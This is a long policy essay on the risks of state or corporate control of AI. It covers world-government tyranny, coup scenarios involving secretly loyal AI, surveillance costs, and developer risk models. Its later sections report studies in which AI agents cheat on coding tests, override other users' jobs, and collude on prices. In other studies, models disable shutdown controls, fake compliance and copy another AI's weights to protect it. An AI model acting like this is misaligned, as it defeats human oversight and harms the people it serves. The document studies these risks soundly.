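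Caplan warns that fear of some other disaster could be used to justify totalitarian rule. Totalitarian movements have always held that the world faces a grave evil and must make great sacrifices to end it. People who exaggerate a danger might persuade countries to unite against it, and the united government might then turn totalitarian. The forum post *Singleton* predicts that a single world government would reduce most of the largest risks, including those from AI, but it also counts a stable world tyranny with mass surveillance as an extinction-level risk.

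Caplan accepts that a small chance of tyranny is the lesser evil if humanity is doomed without drastic action. He thinks history usually favours patience, because countries that did nothing special about poverty often grew rich, while countries that waged total war on it often starved. This is weak evidence about AI, because a government that is slow to deal with poverty can try again ten years later, but it cannot recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. In a 2008 post on Econlib, Caplan wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility of tyranny, and that of all the dangers in the book only nuclear war gave him pause.

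Bostrom suggested to Caplan that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the current international order does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, and the danger was that it might turn totalitarian. When Caplan previewed the chapter on Econlib (2005), a reader made the cleverer objection that a would-be dictator of a world government would have no foreign enemy to use as an excuse. But a dictator can find enemies at home, as Stalin did.

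### Hanson's doubts about world government

Hanson also distrusts world government, but he is less sure that it would last. In *Will World Government Rot?* on Overcoming Bias, he grants that it could prevent wars between states and deal better with global problems, but he objects that it would be a single point of failure. Other countries can survive one country's fatal mistake and learn from it, whereas the same mistake by a world government could be fatal for everyone.

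Hanson also raises the possibility that a world government would decay. Old software and legal codes become tangled and hard to change, and industries with very few firms innovate less. People usually replace old software with a new system, and new firms outgrow old ones, but nothing would be ready to replace a world government. He leaves open whether it would decay or keep improving, as competitive industries do, and whether a simple, loosely connected design would be enough to prevent decay.

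In an earlier post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson predicted that the first attempt at world government would probably promise too much, make people visibly worse off and leave many of them vowing never to try again. That would be unpleasant but temporary. He thinks a competent world government with bad goals would be much worse. Overcoming Bias' *Beware Competent World Govt* explains that existing forms of government do not seem able to manage a whole world, so a world government built on them would probably collapse. Hanson worries that a better method might change this, such as futarchy, his proposal for voters to choose goals and betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve them. AI could also supply the missing competence by giving a central office enough capable AI workers to run a planet.

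Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis holds that some future technology will probably ruin civilisation unless states watch people far more closely. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Overcoming Bias, 2018), Hanson objects that Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger government without looking equally hard for new dangers. He adds that lawyers warn against making law from extreme cases, and that it is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more government against one that calls for less.

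Hanson also wrote that nobody had shown him data in which small groups became more destructive over time. The futurist Anders Sandberg had looked, and found that nuclear weapons were about as lethal per dollar as the AK-47 rifle and needed large support teams. One reader objected that a thief does not pay what a weapon cost to build. That objection applies more strongly to AI than to warheads, because a stolen model costs almost nothing to copy. Hanson's data also stop in 2018, before a single AI model could find thousands of serious software flaws. But even if small groups are becoming more dangerous, his complaint about neglected dangers still applies to state control as a remedy.

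### Soldiers and clerks who can refuse

Rulers have always needed soldiers to fire on command, clerks to process arrests, and everyone else to keep the economy going. If enough of these people refuse, the ruler falls. Robots and AI systems that did all this work would remove that check on the ruler's power unless their designers made them refuse unlawful orders.

In a March 2026 essay, *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives two examples of people in state service acting on their own judgment. In 1989 East German border guards did not shoot the crowds who wanted to cross the Berlin Wall, and the regime collapsed. Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning station when its sensors indicated that five American missiles were on their way. He judged it a false alarm and broke protocol, which may have prevented a nuclear war. Patel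 expects AIs to make up 99% of the workforce within 20 years, in armies and governments as well as companies.

But human refusal has been an unreliable protection. People carried out the killings that Caplan counts, and enough of them obeyed Stalin and Mao to keep both men in power for life. In Caplan's account, the most important refusals came from their successors, who chose to run the system less brutally. Replacing or controlling successors would do more to make a tyranny permanent than replacing soldiers with robots, though robot soldiers would make a massacre easier to order.

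Most research on misaligned AI is meant to stop machines from disobeying the people in charge. Patel points out that if it succeeded perfectly, it would produce an army of extremely obedient employees. He would like AI to have a robust moral sense of its own, but he recognizes that this is difficult because a general would consider a robot misaligned if it refused to fire on a crowd, even though the crowd would consider it virtuous. He thinks companies should offer models with different values, and that it would be very dangerous for the government to choose the values for everyone.

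### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

In an AI-enabled coup, a small group seizes power using AI in place of human supporters. *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways AI could make such a coup possible, even in an established democracy. All three require AI much more capable than the systems that existed when the paper was published.

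**AI that openly obeys one leader.** Suppose tension with a rival country is rising and an army buys robots to replace its soldiers. The head of state insists that the robots obey him, since he is commander-in-chief. The engineers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but in the rush nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. The robots will then obey some illegal orders. A coup would not require a fully automated army, because a few battalions have been enough in the past when they could keep other troops from intervening.

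**AI with a secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company replaces his engineers with AI systems that obey only him. He orders them to build a hidden loyalty to him into the next generation of models, which build it into the generation after that. The army eventually buys robots that run on these models. It tests them carefully and finds nothing wrong, perhaps because its testers have weaker AI than the company or no access to the training data. Later, the robots follow his orders instead of the army's.

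Researchers have already trained "sleeper agents", models that hide an aim until they can act on it. Forethought judged that this deception was still basic and easy to discover, and that it took too much technical work to slip easily into a leading model unnoticed. The need for many engineers protects the public, because any of them might object. That protection weakens as AI takes over the research, and Anthropic calculates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's research.

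**Exclusive access to the best AI.** A few executives or officials might keep the most powerful systems to themselves, perhaps for good safety reasons. Forethought calculates that by 2030 an AI project could run between 1 and 10 billion copies of a human-level system. If each worked five times as many hours as a person, they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Whoever controlled them could secretly design and build weapons or hack into the army's existing robots. Even if the army had no robots, they could attempt a conventional takeover, using AI to plan the propaganda and find loopholes in the constitution.

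A government can create this last danger in the name of safety. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the United States merges its leading AI developers into a single project to protect national security. The project's director, who believes throughout that he is acting responsibly, replaces the staff with AI that answers only to him. He fears that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, so he makes every later system secretly loyal to himself. When the president moves towards war, the director's robots surround the White House.

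Such a coup could also overcome both of Caplan's limits. A ruler might use AI to pursue the same goals indefinitely, without restless deputies and perhaps without a human heir. If AI also made the country far stronger than every other, its ruler could dominate the world and leave no freer neighbours to envy. When Bostrom suggested to Caplan that an AI breakthrough might make conquest possible, Caplan replied that modern communications would stop any country from keeping the breakthrough to itself for long enough. Rival AI companies have since usually caught up with one another within months, which gives Caplan some support. But a lead of months might be enough if AI greatly accelerated its own development.

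### The price of watching every camera

Some tools of control need no robot army. Patel estimated what it would cost to have an AI model watch all of the roughly 100 million security cameras in the United States. An open-weight model can interpret pictures for about ten cents per million tokens, and one picture takes about 1,000 of them. His sum goes as follows:

1. One frame every ten seconds comes to 8,640 frames a day, or about 3.15 million a year, from each camera.
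2. At 1,000 tokens a frame, each camera produces about 3.15 billion tokens a year.
3. At ten cents per million tokens, watching one camera costs about $315 a year.
4. Watching 100 million cameras costs about $31.5 billion a year.

This is roughly $93 for each American, less than the $140 a year Bostrom calculated for his freedom tags. Patel assumes the price falls tenfold every year, which would bring the bill to about $3 billion after one year and $300 million after two. If the price fell only 4.7-fold a year, the slower rate that applies once a capability is a couple of years old, the bill after two years would be about $1.4 billion, which is still small for a national government.

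The estimate covers only the cost of analyzing the images. Many of the cameras are privately owned, and someone would have to connect them, transmit the footage and store the results. The model would also examine 864 billion frames a day, so if it wrongly flagged one in a million, the police would receive 864,000 false alarms daily and need more AI to sort them. These costs would delay a surveillance state but not make it unaffordable.

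Patel argues that the law offers less protection than Americans suppose, because the government needs no warrant to buy or otherwise obtain much of the data people share with banks and phone companies. He overstates this a little, since the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant for a person's phone location history. But the government's lack of staff to examine so much data has been an important safeguard, and AI removes it. Amodei also wants to stop the government from buying such data in bulk, because AI could use it to infer the most private details of every citizen's life.

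Companies cannot prevent mass surveillance by refusing to help. Patel expects that within about a year of the best models becoming good enough, the government could use an open-weight model instead. Caplan's doubt about surveillance remains, because watching the public does not reveal sceptics in the ruling party. But software that can monitor 100 million cameras could also read every official's messages, which might reveal those sceptics.

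### Vague words as a weapon

Patel objects to AI safety law mainly because he thinks terms such as "catastrophic risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk" are so vague that they would hand a power-hungry leader "a fully loaded bazooka". Officials could ban a model as manipulative for telling people that the president's tariffs are misguided, or call a model a threat to national security for refusing to help with mass surveillance. They might also treat a model that would disobey an unconstitutional order as an autonomy risk, and the law would then forbid the one kind of machine that could resist a coup.

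There is evidence that officials stretch the meaning of laws. After 2001, the National Security Agency had legal authority to collect records "relevant" to an investigation. It used this authority to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, arguing that some might later prove useful, and a secret court approved. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon threatened to use one law meant for Huawei's components and another meant for steel mills during the Korean War.

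That dispute weakens Patel's conclusion as well as supporting it. The government found ways to put pressure on an AI company without any AI safety law, so declining to pass one would not have removed that power. A carefully written law might even set explicit limits on what officials may do. For example, a court would be unlikely to find that a chatbot's opinion of tariffs met the numerical test for catastrophic risk in California's SB 53.

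Amodei would similarly allow the government to block a model only for four named risks, with protection against political favouritism. One of the four is loss of control, which is close to Patel's "autonomy risk". An official could argue that a model is out of control whenever it refuses the government's orders. The definition would have to exclude refusals to break the law, though a determined government might still find a friendly judge.

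### Whether the argument proves too much

If the possibility of abuse were enough to rule out AI regulation, it would also rule out police, taxes and armies. The police can frame an innocent man, a tax inspector can ruin a critic, and an army can overthrow its own government, but few people conclude that a country should do without them.

A speaker in IEET's 2008 talk *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* argued that people notice the harm governments do but overlook the harm of having no government. He thought life without a government in Somalia had been worse for the average person than Stalin's worst excesses. That comparison is hard to accept, since the Soviet government killed about 20 million civilians. But the bias he describes is plausible, because people don't blame a missing regulator for a disaster the way they blame a secret police force for its victims.

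People who fear state control of AI therefore have to explain how it differs from ordinary police power. Their best answer is that people can usually correct an abuse by the police. A judge can free the prisoner, voters can remove the minister, and officers can refuse to join in. People can also move abroad, which puts pressure on governments to treat them decently. The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* opposes a world state largely because nobody could leave it. A power is much more dangerous if its holder can use it to disable these corrections. A government can use a robot army this way, but not the power to fine a company for hiding a test result.

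### The same power in a company's hands

Under a weak government, the danger might come from companies instead. Amodei cites the British East India Company, which ruled much of India with its own army, and the tycoons of America's Gilded Age as warnings about firms that capture the state or start to behave like one. He doubts that either governments or companies can safely be fully trusted with AI, and wants checks on both. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, January 2026) quoted him saying that AI-enabled authoritarianism "terrifies me". He then added AI companies to his list of dangers, and admitted that this was awkward to say as the head of one.

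Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects a greater danger than government officials or foreign spies when it comes to secret loyalties in AI systems. Chief executives can give orders to the systems that build the next model, and few laws require them to disclose how capable those systems are. A minister who wanted to put a secret loyalty in a model would first have to get it past the company.

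Amodei told CBS News in September 2026 (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*) that he was uncomfortable with a private company building this technology. But he feared that a single government could abuse it just as easily, and preferred some kind of joint oversight by elected governments. Two months later, he warned in an essay that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). He has an interest in appearing trustworthy, though an executive who wanted only to protect his own power would be unlikely to publicize the danger.

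Joint oversight would prevent any one president from controlling AI alone. It would also be a step toward the world government that Caplan fears, which he expects to grow out of agencies set up to handle global problems. His example was a global environmental agency that could enforce its decisions and would end up running much of its members' domestic policy. An AI agency with power over every large data centre might do the same. The risk depends largely on whether a member could leave and whether its own courts and army would remain outside the agency's control.

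### Safety rules and command

"State control" can mean a government that sets limits on private AI or one that owns and commands it. The risk of tyranny is a stronger argument against ownership and command than against limits. A ruler who wants robots that obey only him must control them, and a director who wants exclusive access to AI benefits when the state merges rival projects into one. A rule that makes companies report dangerous abilities gives a ruler or director neither control nor exclusive access, and it may let parliament and the public discover what he is building.

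Forethought therefore wants governments to regulate AI developers, but to avoid a single central project unless one is needed to reduce other risks. Its proposals include checking AI systems for secret loyalties, which companies might not do if no law required it. People whose greatest fear is a coup thus have a reason to support some regulation.

A licensing official who can only block releases may still gain some control over what a model does, especially if the official need not give reasons. A delay may cost a company a fortune, so the official can hint that approval would come sooner if the model stopped refusing certain requests. The danger is smaller if the law lists the grounds for denying a license and a court can quickly overrule the official.

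Patel is closer to the supporters of regulation than his attack on their vocabulary suggests. He says the strongest objection to his case is that the most powerful technology in history can hardly go unregulated, and he concedes that rules could help companies slow down together. He admits he does not know how to design a regulator that would not tempt a despot. In the meantime, he would ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, and pass laws against government abuses, such as AI surveillance. He compares AI with industrialisation, which produced chemical weapons and bombers. Free countries responded by restricting particular weapons, without letting the state take over every factory.

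Patel rejects a government takeover. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that it would be insane for the US government to let a San Francisco start-up develop superintelligence. Patel replies that nobody is qualified to develop it, including the Pentagon and the White House. His case depends on his expectation that many companies will remain competitive, and he would change his mind if one company pulled so far ahead that it might take over the world.

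## Whether many developers are safer than one

The competition that Patel counts on also adds risk, because each extra company could make a fatal mistake. People who want a single government project worry most about those mistakes. Their opponents reply that rivals of similar strength can contain one developer's failure, as Hanson expects, and that a would-be dictator could not gain control by seizing just one developer.

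### The unilateralist's curse

More developers can increase risk even if they all mean well. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members can each take a step that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous discovery. If each member acts on her own judgment, the group will take the step more often than it should, even if all of them care only about the common good, because one member who overestimates the benefit is enough. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse.

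Suppose that releasing a model would do 1 unit of net harm. Each developer estimates the net benefit with a normally distributed error that has a standard deviation of 1 unit, and releases the model if the estimate is above zero. One developer would wrongly release it 16% of the time. With five developers whose errors are independent, at least one would release it 58% of the time. If the five decided by majority vote, they would release it only 3% of the time. Bostrom and his colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position give weight to what the others think before acting alone.

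The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If the release would do 1 unit of good and all five developers had to agree to it, they would wrongly block it 58% of the time. Buterin's AI chips have this weakness because they need signatures from three bodies.

The principle has only limited historical support. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum essay, points out that Bostrom and his colleagues concede this. For example, Stanislav Petrov acted alone when he treated the Soviet missile warning as a false alarm, and few people wish he had conformed.

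Another essay, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, argues that the curse does not affect every kind of agent. A developer who knows that others are judging the same question can demand stronger evidence before acting. In the example, if each of the five developers released the model only when its own estimate was above about 0.8 units, the chance that anyone released it would fall back to 16%. Companies could do this without a government, but commercial pressure pushes them to release on weaker evidence.

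### Five companies or one state project

In a simple model, *N* developers work independently and each has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. Nobody knows the real numbers, but as an illustration, if *p* is 2% and there are five developers, the total risk is 9.6%.

Now suppose one state project with the same *p* replaces them. There is also a probability *q* that someone captures the project and uses it to set up a tyranny, which the model counts as equally bad. The total risk is 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), and the state project is safer only if

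*q* < 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* − 1)

With five companies, the limit is 7.8%, so someone should prefer the companies if they think the project has a 10% chance of ending in dictatorship, but the project if they think the chance is 2%.

So far the model leaves out the companies' ability to contain one another's failures. Suppose rivals stop half of all failures before they become catastrophic. The companies' total risk drops to 4.9%, while the state project's risk stays at 2% because it has no rivals. The limit on *q* falls to about 3%.

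| Number of companies | Limit on *q* if rivals contain no failures | Limit on *q* if rivals contain half |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | The state project is never safer |
| 3 | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 16.6% | 7.7% |

If rivals contained four out of five failures, five companies would be about as safe as one state project that nobody could capture.

The head of one of the five companies might also seize power. If the chance of that were 3%, the limit without containment would rise from 7.8% to 10.5%. The comparison therefore depends on how much more likely a takeover is under a state project than under private companies.

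### Shared flaws and racing

Real developers are not fully independent, because they use similar methods, hire one another's staff and train on much of the same text. If all five companies had exactly the same flaw, either all of them would fail or none would, and the total risk would be 2%, the same as for one project. The state project would then have no advantage, and any chance of capture would make it the worse choice.

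But when companies' AIs share a flaw, a company whose own AI is failing cannot contain a rival's. Shared flaws therefore lower the companies' total risk if rivals would otherwise have contained few failures, and raise it if rivals would have contained more than four in five.

Models from different companies appear to share some flaws but not others. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models from six companies, and all eight sometimes acted to protect another AI from being shut down. By contrast, *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which some models never cheated and one always did, on coding tasks that no model could complete honestly.

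Racing strengthens the case for a single project, at least at first. If competition led each company to cut corners and doubled its *p* to 4%, the total risk from five companies would be 18.5%. A state project that stayed at 2% would be safer unless *q* was above 16.8%.

A state can also race. If regulation kept the companies at 2% while a state project rushed to beat China and reached 4%, the limit on *q* would fall to 5.8%. A Chinese project does not affect the limit if it carries the same risk under both arrangements, but it does if the creation of an American state project causes China to hurry.

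### Hadshar and Davidson on a single Western project

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examined these effects in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do nearly all the useful work people can do.

Merging the Western projects would end the race between them, but Hadshar and Davidson think the gain may be smaller than it looks. Teams inside the merged project might still compete, and regulation could reduce racing between companies without a merger. Competition can also improve safety when companies scrutinise one another's systems, or when customers want safer products and can tell which are safer. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for signs of misalignment and published what they found.

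A single Western project could make competition with China safer or more dangerous. Pooling the West's chips would speed up its work, and with a longer lead the United States could pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might pool its own chips in response, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of new ones. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop.

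It is also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure than several. It would have fewer systems to defend and could use the government's best protection. It would also be a more valuable target, so foreign spies might attack it sooner and harder. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could instead provide or require strong security at several companies.

They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. A company with competitors has to sell its best models or lose customers, but a monopoly could keep them for itself, leaving everyone else with weaker AI. Fewer outside experts could discover a secret loyalty in its systems. The project would also work more closely with the government than several companies could, if only because there is just one president to deal with. Its designers could add safeguards, such as letting many companies adapt and sell its models.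 But the project could abandon these policies more easily, because its commercial survival wouldn't depend on them.

Hadshar and Davidson disagree with people who think rising training costs make a merger inevitable. They argue that higher costs point to fewer projects, but not necessarily to one. If AGI earns more than twice what it costs to build, two projects can split the revenue and both cover their costs.

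They think nobody should be confident either way, but their best guess is that centralising would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. This guess depends partly on their estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%, and they accept that a higher risk could change their conclusion. It also depends on governments being able to regulate racing between companies, because much of the case against a merger fails if governments cannot.

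Hadshar and Davidson also suggest compromises. A central project might do only the first stage of training and the safety tests, then share models close to the frontier with private companies. Or the companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable model. This second option would be a form of licensing, so people who reject a state project may still want substantial state control.

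### Aschenbrenner's project and an international one

Aschenbrenner reached the opposite conclusion in *Situational Awareness*, his 2024 series of essays. He thinks a start-up cannot protect its models from Chinese spies, and that a theft would wipe out America's lead. With a two-year lead, the country could spend an extra six months making a dangerous system safe, but with a two-month lead it would have to keep racing. He does not insist on formal nationalisation, and suggests that companies might work for the government much as Lockheed Martin does.

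He also trusts the state more than a company, because elections, courts and the military chain of command have restrained the use of terrible weapons for generations. A chief executive with superintelligent AI would answer to almost nobody. In the model's terms, he thinks *q* is low and that theft makes private development much more dangerous. His argument about the lead is strong if the project is harder to steal from, but his argument about restraint is weaker, because AI could replace the soldiers and officials who make those restraints work.

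An international project might be harder for one leader to capture. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* sketches one modelled on Intelsat, the organisation that countries set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win ordinary decisions. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would require two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The data centres would be divided equally between the United States and the other founders, and every founder's leaders would have access to switches that could disable the centres.

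The plan's weakness is that its strongest member has to accept limits on itself. The author concedes that the United States might not tolerate the switches. The author has also become more hesitant about the plan since first writing it, partly because of a growing belief that companies may solve misalignment for commercial reasons.

### Sanders's plan to own half of each company

Senator Bernie Sanders would leave the companies separate and make the public part-owner of them all. His bill, introduced in June 2026, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the biggest AI companies, payable in shares. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* values the shares at about $7 trillion. A yearly payout of 5% would come to $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each American. A seven-member commission would vote the shares and could block decisions it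 thought would harm the public. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

An owner with a stake in every company has a reason to discourage racing. In the earlier example of firms A and B, someone who owned half of each would receive 40 if both tested their models, 20 if only one did, and nothing if both rushed, and so would vote for testing at both. But if a president filled the commission with loyalists, it could pressure the whole industry at once. The danger is smaller than with a single state project, because holding half the votes makes it easier to block a company's plans than to give it orders.

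The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security expert Bruce Schneier share the senator's aims but doubt that ownership would achieve them. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they argue that the government would come to want whatever raised the companies' value. They point to Norway, whose state fund owns large stakes in oil companies. In their view, this has not made the companies greener, and dependence on oil has held back the government's climate policy. A commission that had to fund a popular yearly payment might similarly allow a risky model because it was profitable. Norway's fund at least limits its holdings to 10% of any listed company, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*.

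Sanders and Schneier would instead tax the companies and have public institutions build competing AI. Their example is Apertus, a model that Swiss universities and public servants built on public supercomputers. This would add a developer rather than remove several. Apertus is far less capable than the best private models, so it adds little to the risk of catastrophe but also could not contain a failure of one of those models.

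Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes all government stakes in AI companies. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to the article in which Senator Sanders first proposed the plan, he argues that people discover which ideas work through competition. A government with a stake would have to decide which firms to support and which technical solutions to develop. Thierer prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

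When the bill appeared, R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* added that lenders might expect the government to rescue companies in which it held a stake, even though the bill forbids bailouts. Lenders would then watch the companies' risks less carefully. Washington has repeatedly rescued enterprises that it sponsored, even though their bonds stated that it did not guarantee them. The paper also argued that presidents would want companies to make high payments before an election. Both arguments concern financial risk, but a company that expects a rescue may also take more chances with safety.

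The same article wrongly says that the tax would fall on gross receipts and take money that companies need for research. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would pay in shares and so keep their cash. Investors might still pay less for new shares if they feared another such tax, which would make it harder for companies to raise money. A Republican Congress was unlikely to pass the bill, according to Roll Call. But President Trump had said that month that AI companies might give "pieces" of themselves to the public, so the idea of public ownership may survive even if the bill fails.

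### Whether AIs check one another

Rivals can contain a failure only if somebody notices it and acts. As companies hand more work to AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks by themselves), the one who notices will increasingly be another AI. Two experiments from 2026 tested how well groups of agents protect a shared interest.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked AI agents to build a program to decide which hospital patients needed treatment for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient at or below $1,000. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. In some runs a single agent did the whole job, and in others a manager agent divided it among eight coders. The researchers repeated each arrangement about 30 times with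 each of five Anthropic models.

The teams usually built less safe programs than the single agent did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only 1 point for the weaker Sonnet 4.6. But the gap did not always grow with the model's ability. When the agents built a program to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

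Much of the trouble in the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, each group member's tendency to leave a problem to somebody else. Teams tested the finished program less often than single agents did, noticed fewer dangerous results, and were less likely to fix the ones they noticed. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams. The difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found a danger and tried to fix it. The same explanation worked less well for the news task.

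Asking the agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and appoint one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that worked for different people but had to share something. It covered 77 scenarios in four settings, with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In one setting, researchers shared a computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single Claude Opus 5 agent acting for everyone achieved 64% of the best possible result. When each researcher had a separate Opus 5 agent and the agents could exchange messages, they achieved 30%.

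Larger groups did worse, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from 4 to 16 agents. OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents often stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent, which Opus 5 never did. Groups in which this happened usually got better results. So agents that are willing to interfere might contain a rival's mistake, but they can also override other people.

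A few rules sometimes made separate agents more successful than a single one. In a simulated clinic, each urgent patient's agent had to find an appointment in a full calendar. The separate Opus 5 agents succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for one agent serving everybody. After the researchers told every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from any caller and book before ending the call, the separate agents succeeded 95.3% of the time.

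The agents in *Aligning AI Teams* resemble departments of one company more than rival companies. They share a goal, a manager and a model, so they gain nothing by exposing one another's mistakes and probably have the same blind spots. The agents in *Worse Together* are closer to rivals because they serve different people, but each group ran on a single model. A real company may win customers by exposing a competitor's flaw, and it can sue if a competitor's AI damages its property. Neither experiment included a dangerous AI that the others could have stopped, so both are weak evidence about containment.

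Diffusion of responsibility is the result most likely to apply to companies. Every company has a reason to watch its own product, but none is responsible for the combined effect of all their products. The nearest equivalent of the safety lead would be a regulator with authority over every company, which would bring back some of the risk of capture.

### Reporting another AI or protecting it

Ozer and his colleagues came closer to testing whether one AI will report another. They formed 420 teams, each with three agents running on the same model, and used seven models. Every agent received a coding task in which one test contradicted the instructions, so honest work could not pass. A fourth member, which the researchers controlled, then posted that it had cheated, posted that it had reported the problem honestly, or stayed silent.

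Agents cheated in 66% of cases after the confession, 63% after silence and 56% after the honest message. Among those that cheated, the share that called cheating normal rose from 3% after silence to 14% after the confession. Contact between AIs may therefore spread bad habits and make the AIs more likely to fail together.

The models differed far more in whether they told anyone about the confession. Claude models mentioned it in 87% to 97% of their final reports, and the other companies' models in 0% to 20%. Containment might therefore depend heavily on which company's AI is watching. The test was also easy, because the cheat had confessed and the agents did not have to detect the cheating.

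*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* gives more reason for concern, because containing a dangerous AI may mean shutting it down. The researchers told models about their past dealings with another AI but never asked them to protect it. The models still gave deliberately wrong answers, disabled shutdown controls, pretended to comply and tried to copy the other AI's weights to another server. They did this in up to 99% of cases, and sometimes protected AIs that had been uncooperative. Fortune (2026) quoted the researchers' suggestion that models may have a general aversion to harming other agents, or may be imitating the human instinct to protect others.

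Two Claude models were among those that protected other AIs in one experiment, but newer Claude models reported the cheat almost every time in the other. The newer models may be better behaved, or it may be easier to report misconduct than to help shut down the culprit. The experiments differ in too many ways to tell which.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an incident outside the laboratory in which a swarm of OpenAI agents shared hacking techniques on a message board. Investigators found no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others. But these agents were working on the same side, so the incident does not show how a rival company's AI would have behaved.

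Competing AIs might also join forces. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments in which Claude agents sometimes fought over shared work and sometimes colluded on prices. Price fixing is far from an alliance against humanity, but it is cooperation at the expense of the people competition is supposed to protect. If AIs from rival companies covered up one another's dangerous failures, containment would depend on human staff finding out in time. If the staff never did, the limit on *q* in the five-company example would rise from 3% back to 7.8%.

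## What happened when the US government restricted AI models in 2026

People have so far had to guess how likely officials are to misuse control over AI. The US government provided some evidence in 2026, when it first tried to cut Anthropic off from federal business and then held back the most capable models.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive hacking, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon picks and attacks its own targets. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude or block a forbidden use, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of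 California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough to run such weapons, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

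On February 24, 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier whose products might endanger its systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because together they implied that Anthropic was both essential and a danger to national security.

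Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the changeover. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, including nonmilitary business. He made the formal determination on March 3. On March 4, Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified the label, was still exchanging contract drafts with Amodei and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

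### The military's case against a supplier's veto

An army that needs a company's permission to use software may not get that permission in the middle of a war. Michael told the California court about a December 2025 meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use, but Michael wrote that the episode made him doubt whether the software would keep working.

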